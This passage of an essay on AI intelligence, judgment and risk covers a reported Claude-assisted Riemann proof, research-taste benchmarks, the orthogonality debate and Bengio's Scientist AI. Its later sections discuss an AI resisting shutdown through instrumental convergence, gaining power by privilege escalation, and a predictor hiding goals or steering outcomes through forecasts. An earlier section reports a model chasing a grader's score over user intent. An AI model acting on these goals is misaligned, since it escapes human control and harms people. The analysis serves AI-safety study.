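Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement about function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. A proof by Sergei Stepanov relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated. For example, the equation (x − 2)³ = 0 has the root 2 three times. Mathematicians can detect multiplicity by differentiating a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, so a large part of the problem was finding a substitute for differentiation.

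Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the pair work on combining two quite different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and guided the work to a similar situation in number theory. This led them to link constructions called theta lifts into a chain, each link imitating some multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million would take a chain of 1,000. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and says there were tens of such moments. By this account, Claude was ahead once the two reached the right situation. Alpöge admits to little mastery of some of the mathematics used in the proof.

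The suggested length fits Peirce's scheme for abduction quite well. If a chain of √X links could supply the missing multiplicity, the argument would work, so there was reason to try it. Nobody had given Claude a list of lengths or methods to choose from. Even if Claude only recombined existing mathematics, a new connection between existing areas was one of the two things Tao had said a proof might need, and finding such connections is what Fodor thought so hard to explain. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the claim that computers can't form good hypotheses, though a person chose the problem and the starting point.

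The proof is much weaker evidence about weighing a hypothesis against everything else one knows, because in mathematics a proof settles the matter. Alpöge released this one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's checker accepted all 175,187 files, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1.48 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Like McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program, these checkers can verify an argument but not find one. With such a checker, a mathematician or a model can try a strange idea and find out whether it works. Leverrier had no such check for Vulcan, and astronomers searched for it for decades.

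People disagree about how far the ability extends. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods to generalise to anything one can definitely test, including ways of improving AI. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove it and still struggle to plan a wedding.

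There is some evidence from outside mathematics. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 into sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for them. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. To do this it had to form hypotheses about each game, but again it could soon tell from the next move whether a guess was right.

### Reckoning and judgment

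For many decisions no check is available, and people have to rely on judgment. Judgment is the central subject of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith. Smith called what computers do "reckoning". He used "judgment" to mean careful deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Someone with judgment knows that a description of the world can differ from the world itself, and cares about the difference.

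Suppose a hospital program calculates drug doses from patients' weights, and someone types 7 kilograms for an adult instead of 70. The program gives the correct dose for 7 kilograms. A pharmacist notices that no adult weighs so little and goes to check. Much of what the pharmacist adds is abduction, inferring a typing mistake because it would explain the odd figure, and a language model can often spot this sort of error too. But the pharmacist also cares whether the patient gets the right dose, which is separate from inference, since a colleague could infer the mistake just as well and still sign the form.

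So judgment in Smith's sense includes something besides inference. It is less clear that intelligence includes it too. We would call the colleague irresponsible, or worse, but not stupid. The colleague resembles AIXI's "twin sister", which works out which lever gives more reward and then pulls the other.

Smith could make the stronger claim that a system with no commitment to the world doesn't know what it is talking about, so its symbols aren't about the patient at all. Commitment would then be necessary for inferring anything about the patient, rather than an addition to inference. This claim resembles Searle's position and is just as hard to test, because a careful reckoning system and a system with judgment might act alike in every case anyone examines.

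### Wisdom as knowing one's limits

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist who studies wisdom, takes an approach that is easier to measure. In a 2024 paper on wise machines, Samuel Johnson, Grossmann and colleagues describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis can't solve, for example because the situation is new or the goals conflict. They think AI systems are weakest at metacognitive strategies, in which a reasoner monitors and manages its own thinking. These include recognising the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's perspectives and adapting to the context.

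Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, deducts three for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". A system that wants the highest score should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Two systems would each get 80 of 100 questions right if they answered them all. The first answers them all and scores 80 − 60 = 20. The second declines 20 questions, 15 of which it would have got wrong, and scores 75 − 15 = 60. It knows no more about the subject than the first, but it is better at predicting its own mistakes. Predicting one's own mistakes is also inference, applied to the reasoner itself, so this part of wisdom widens inference without going beyond it.

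Other findings fit the identity claim less easily. In 2014, Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. People reasoned more wisely about the friend's trouble, and were more willing to admit what they didn't know, for instance. The difference disappeared when they considered their own trouble from an outsider's point of view. Presumably they had the same ability to infer in each case but used it differently. The identity claim is about ability, so this result doesn't refute it, but the claim then leaves out something that most people would want from an intelligent adviser.

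*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws a similar contrast in its review of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which it credits with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". It reports that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. Working that out from a short request is abduction, so this looks like poor inference about people. But Mowshowitz also finds the model very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. A model that understood the request but pursued the grade anyway can look the same from the outside, even though it made no mistake of inference.

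### Two tests that seem to disagree

Scientists need judgment, which they often call research taste, to decide what to work on and which experiments to run. The results of two tests from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether AI models have research taste.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal 60 per cent of the time. The rest did no better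 than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. Part of the gap comes from one error. In 18 pairs, both proposals responded to the same question, and the instructions told raters not to focus on how well each proposal answered it. The models received these instructions but focused on it anyway. Baig and colleagues found that removing the question raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. Like Dennett's robots, the models misjudged relevance, though they did so by giving too much weight to one thing rather than by considering too many.

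*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a much more favourable picture. It sets eight problems in AI development, such as choosing data for pretraining a language model. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model studies the report before proposing the next experiment. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in results should reflect the choice of experiments, not programming skill. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

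Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt. Even within this test, the pace of progress depends on the measure. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, ignoring the computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, without accelerating.

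### What each test measures

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and say that their test doesn't cover picking problems. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* makes a similar division between strategic taste, which is about what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is about how to tackle it. A researcher can be good at one and poor at the other. TASTE is mostly about strategic taste, since judges had to say which whole proposal was better.

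Two more tests fall between these. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and the later Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time. This suggests that models were improving, but it doesn't show that they had better judgment than the researchers, because staff had picked moments when the person went wrong. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, in which models judge whether the method in each of 1,099 real research proposals is sound.

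| Test | What the model decides | What settles the right answer | Results to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiments to run on a set problem | A score on hidden data | After every experiment |
| Anthropic's session test | The next step in an investigation | An AI judge that knows how the session ended | Only those from before the wrong turn |
| SoundnessBench | Whether a proposed method is sound | Labels based on reviewers' opinions | None |
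| TASTE | Which of two proposals is better | One confident researcher's preference | None |

Feedback makes a large difference. Someone whose ideas work only 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but needs a test to show which idea worked. TasteVal rewards a model for good first guesses and for learning from its failures, whereas TASTE allows one guess and no experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, which could overstate how much of research AI can automate.

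The two benchmarks also determine the right answers differently. TasteVal scores models against hidden data, so a model can't do well by sharing experts' prejudices. On TASTE, a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. This could happen, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. After discussion and the selection of clear cases, though, they agreed far more often than the models did, so they probably saw something the models missed, unless they just shared the same fashions. Readers of the *TASTE* post also objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the models used few tokens and couldn't search the web or discuss their answers. Better conditions might change both sides' choices.

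These results fit the pattern of the Riemann proof. Models now form and test hypotheses very well when they can check them against the world or with a proof checker, but there is much less evidence that their judgment is good when they can't. Anthropic also reports that large gaps remain in how well Claude chooses goals, although it thinks research taste may be just another skill that models lack at first and later acquire.

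Some of what remains may not be inference. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that even if AI could do every task with a measurable result, people would still have to decide which measurements were worth improving and why. Suppose one project has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem that a researcher values at 100, and another has an 80 per cent chance of solving one valued at 20. The first has an expected value of 20 and the second 16, so the researcher should choose the first. A colleague who accepts both probabilities but values the second problem at 30 should choose the second project, which then has an expected value of 24. They may settle the disagreement by working out what each solution would lead to, which would be more inference. If they agree on all the consequences and still rank them differently, neither has made an error of inference.

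## Which kind of intelligence the arguments about superintelligence require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that how well a mind reasons does not determine what it wants. Many arguments that superintelligent AI would be dangerous rely on this claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what "intelligence" means, and Bostrom has used the word in two ways.

### Bostrom's two uses of "intelligence"

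In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis, according to which intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Almost any level of intelligence could therefore go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. A superintelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is not a claim that such a machine is likely, or that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they wanted. Bostrom also allows some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

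Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". All of these are inference in the intermediate sense, reaching conclusions from evidence or a model of the world. To show how little this definition requires, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in this sense.

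If intelligence is the ability to reach correct conclusions, as the identity claim says, then most of the orthogonality thesis follows. A more intelligent agent will have more accurate beliefs, but its goals can stay the same unless some beliefs make whoever holds them want something new. The philosopher David Hume denied that beliefs alone can do this. Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh the effect of any belief.

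In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that performs far better than people "in virtually all domains of interest". This definition is based on performance, and it seems to cover moral thinking as well as planning.

The argument that superintelligence is dangerous combines the orthogonality thesis with a second claim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent will usually achieve more of its final goal, whatever that goal is, if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal and has more resources. A paperclip maker therefore has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If it were also superintelligent, people might be unable to stop it.

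### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that this case for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, depends on a change in the meaning of "intelligence".

1. The usual argument has two premises. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
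2. The premise about control is plausible only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which is the human kind but more of it.
3. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system with more general intelligence than people could do so too.
4. The premise about goals is therefore plausible only if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal without assessing the goal.
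5. An argument is valid only if its terms keep the same meaning throughout.
6. Therefore the argument is invalid, and using one meaning throughout would make at least one premise false.

The mistake would be like arguing that feathers are light, that nothing light is dark, and that feathers are therefore never dark.

Müller and Cannon doubt that using instrumental intelligence in both premises would repair the argument, because programs that play Go far better than any person already have instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its electricity supply or the people who might switch it off. They compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

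Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual argument about superintelligence, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it could never work out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and rule out the third. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this type, though they accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

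### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. In his view, a superintelligent AI could think about its final goal, and might sometimes do so, but would rarely change it.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal. It would switch only in unusual cases. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems.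 The paperclip maker would then switch because that is the best way to get more paperclips.

Häggström also denies that the line between AlphaGo+++'s possible and impossible thoughts is arbitrary. The program can consider any thought that people can, but considering a thought is different from accepting it. A more intelligent agent is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The claim that some things matter more than winning at Go is also false if "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go".

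This seems right about the electricity supply, because a program can judge whether something is relevant by whether it affects the program's chances of winning, and the electricity supply does. The program can apply this test to everything in the world without ever having a reason to give up the goal of winning. Similarly, Müller and Cannon's general gives up a battle to win the war, which changes an instrumental goal but not the final one.

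### Is reflection on goals more inference?

Much of what people call reflecting on their goals is inference. Suppose a medical student wants to be a surgeon. She realises that she wants this mainly to please her father, and then learns that he would be just as pleased if she became a teacher. She gives up surgery after two inferences, but she still wants to please her father. To question that, she would have to start from something else she values, such as her independence. She can infer that two of her values conflict, but she can't infer which to prefer unless she already cares about something that favours one of them.

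This weakens Müller and Cannon's appeal to human experience. They say that a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that goal and abandon it. The person presumably could, but they would also want company, rest and variety, and could judge the counting by those desires, while an agent with only one final goal has nothing else to judge it by.

Häggström's reply has a weakness too, because he assumes that the AI has a single, stable final goal. He admits that this is partly circular, since the possibility of such goals is part of the dispute. Developers of current language models do not write a final goal into them. The models get whatever goals they have from training on human text and from rewards, and these goals may be as mixed as a person's. Such a system might revise its goals after reflection. But this would make people safe only if the revised goals were reliably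 good for them, and people who have reflected at length have reached very different conclusions about how to live.

Reflection would be more reliable if there were moral facts to discover. Häggström lists three conditions for this to protect us: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and anyone who learns it will act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute all three parts. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the combination is false and zero if it is true. Someone who gives the combination a 30 per cent chance of being true should then put the risk at 7 per cent, which is still far from negligible. The risk may be above zero even if the combination is true. If the true morality says only to maximise pleasure, an AI that obeyed it might convert all matter, including us, into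 whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Bostrom responded differently to the possibility of moral facts, suggesting that an agent might reason perfectly about means but lack some faculty it needs to grasp those facts. This preserves the orthogonality thesis, but such an agent would understand morality less well than people do. It would therefore fit the 2014 definition of superintelligence only because that definition says "virtually all" domains. Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in two different ways.

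The difference between the two kinds of intelligence weakens the argument for AI risk less than its critics think, because the argument needs neither of its original premises. To be dangerous, an AI would need to be very good at finding ways to achieve its goals in many domains, such as engineering, persuasion and computer security, but it would not need to exceed people at moral thought. The argument also doesn't require every goal to be compatible with every level of intelligence, only that great skill at achieving goals doesn't guarantee goals that are safe for people. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström an intermediate possibility in which reflection leads AI systems towards a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then have fewer goals to choose from than the orthogonality thesis implies, but they would still have to make sure that a system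 started close enough to a good one.

### Does intelligence bring power?

An AI with dangerous goals would also need the power to achieve them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, doubts that intelligence is a good guide to who has power. When someone asked what intelligence was, Patel defined it as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The questioner replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

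The alternative is to define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. Physicists have this skill but don't run the world, and Patel suspects that extreme power correlates with it even less than with height. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. So training AI systems to be good at tasks such as programming doesn't necessarily make them powerful.

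The example of the rulers works only against a crude version of the first definition. A president achieves a great deal because of the office, and a physicist who became president would command the same army. To compare two people's abilities, we would have to see how far each got from the same starting position, and repeat this for many different positions, much as universal intelligence averages over environments. Stalin, a cobbler's son, did rise a long way, but his rise shows great ability at one kind of struggle in very unusual circumstances, rather than success in a wide range of them.

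The physicists are a better example, but people's intelligence varies only over a fairly narrow range. Among professional basketball players, height may be a poor predictor of who scores most, yet hardly any short people become professionals. A reader of Patel's blog similarly asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Humans keep chimpanzees in zoos, and the gap in intelligence between the two species is much larger than any gap between humans.

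*Intelligence as privilege escalation* uses this comparison but notes that much human power belongs to "keyholders", people whom our institutions allow to use an army, a bank account or a factory. Early humans had no such locks to get past, because humans hadn't created them yet. "Privilege escalation" is a hacker's term for gaining permissions that nobody granted. An AI might gain power this way, but doing so may become harder as people put more of the world behind well-designed locks. Patel's point about authority therefore remains important, though programming skill may bring more power than he suggests because it also helps with breaking into computer systems.

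Patel compares AI systems with individual people, which may be the wrong comparison. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model pursuing the same goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues likewise expect AI systems to benefit from fast communication between millions of copies, while people can exchange information only as fast as they can speak, write and read. A thousand copies working around the clock would put in 168,000 hours in a week, which would take one person about 80 years at 40 hours a week. A thousand copies are not always a thousand times as productive, though, because some tasks can't be divided among them and identical copies may all make the same mistake.

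Some of Patel's evidence supports part of this reply. He notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but that many people like Trevithick together helped Britain build an empire. He also cites the economist Garett Jones's finding that IQ is only modestly correlated with individual income but strongly correlated with national success. The national correlation is hard to interpret, because rich countries can afford the schooling and health care that raise test scores. Still, if clever people gain power as a group that they don't gain individually, groups of clever machines might too. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, and a firm run by a thousand copies of one model would be both a firm and a single AI. The remaining disagreement is about whether the copies would cooperate as well as their shared origin suggests, and how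 long they would need people's permission to act.

### An inference machine without goals

If danger requires both intelligence and goals, developers could try to build intelligent systems without goals. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would take this approach and let prediction keep improving, whereas limits based on perplexity would restrict how well a model predicts.

Bengio and colleagues say a dangerous agent has three properties: intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning; affordances, which are the actions open to it; and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with complete locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but can't act on the world. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals. It would only give the probability that an answer is true.

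The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and weights them much as Solomonoff induction does, favouring short theories that fit the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories. Neural networks approximate both steps, because no computer could do the full calculation.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because a theory can be much simpler than its consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. Once the world model has found good theories, it can generate unlimited practice examples for the inference machine, just as Go programs learned by playing against themselves. More computing power should then bring the inference machine's answers closer to the correct probability for the given data and starting assumptions.

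Averaging matters most when the system has to check the actions of other AI systems, which is one of its main intended uses. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the patch only fixes a bug, with a 1 per cent risk of serious failure, and a 30 per cent chance that it also disables a backup, with a 90 per cent risk. A system that relied on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 1 per cent. Scientist AI would estimate it at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 90 = 27.7 per cent, and a safeguard that blocked any action with a risk above 5 per cent would stop the patch.

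### How training is supposed to keep goals out

Scientist AI has to predict people without adopting their habits and goals. A language model may pick these up because it learns to continue human text, which people write to persuade, flatter and deceive. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) therefore propose rewriting the training data. If a web page says that a drug is safe, the data would record who claimed this and when. That the drug is safe would be a separate statement, whose probability the system has to infer. One possible explanation of the claim would be that its author wants to sell the drug.

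They also require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that a prediction's consequences cannot affect the training. A forecaster paid for every sunny day would have a reason to change the weather if they could, unlike one who only had to explain a fixed set of past records. This requirement rules out the usual kinds of reinforcement learning but allows step-by-step reasoning, in which a second network generates intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, and the predictor estimates how likely they are and what follows from them.

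The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm even with a safeguard in place. The reasoning is that a disaster would require the predictor to underestimate harm in many answers at once, and nothing in training rewards this. For example, if a disaster took 20 such errors, each with an independent one in ten chance, its probability would be one in 10^20. But a predictor with a hidden goal wouldn't make its errors independently, since the same goal would produce all of them. The safety argument therefore depends on such predictors being rare to begin with and on training not favouring them by accident. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but they haven't tested it on a finished system. Their paper specifies what rewriting the data must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for doing it.

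### Can inference be separated from agency?

Even a system that only answers questions can influence the world. Suppose someone asks it whether a bank will fail. If it publishes a probability of 95 per cent, customers may withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it publishes 5 per cent, customers leave their money in and the bank probably survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy doesn't determine which to give, and a system with a hidden preference could choose the one that leads to the outcome it prefers. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The question then has a single correct answer, though that answer may become wrong once people read it.

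Other critics expect goals to appear without anyone intending them. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* argues that a powerful generator of hypotheses will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its world model and reality could have the same effect as lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues would give the system no memory from one question to the next. They add that a theory with a hidden agenda has to be longer, so the system would give it much less weight. This is a good reason to doubt that the system would accept such a theory, but a weaker reason to rule out the network doing the calculations developing an agenda of its own.

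Inference may also need some agency to work well, because a learner often has to act to get evidence, as in the example of the two levers. Bengio and colleagues would have the system propose the experiments expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and people could carry them out. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment that is certain to show which is true provides one bit of information, and one for which both predict the same result provides none. Choosing experiments this way is itself inference, but preferring informative ones is a limited kind of goal. Bengio and colleagues recognise that this preference could favour tampering with the sources of information, and would exclude such tampering from the experiments the system considers.

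The most serious difficulty is that someone could easily put the goals back. A short program could ask Scientist AI which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the action, add the result to the next question, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop, which closely resembles AIXI, a design that is mostly prediction plus a rule for choosing the action with the highest expected reward. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* says that enough intelligence can lead to affordances and goal-directedness "trivially". That is close to true if it means that a user could add the loop, but too strong if it means that a predictor will add it by itself, since predicting which action would achieve an aim is different from wanting to achieve it.

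Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the idea is more compatible with agency than his earlier presentations suggested. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code supplies whatever agency a task needs, and the predictor checks each proposed action for harm. People could inspect this code, but a goal that a neural network learned in training may be impossible to find. Someone could still remove the check to misuse the predictor, so Bengio and colleagues also call for security measures, laws and international treaties.
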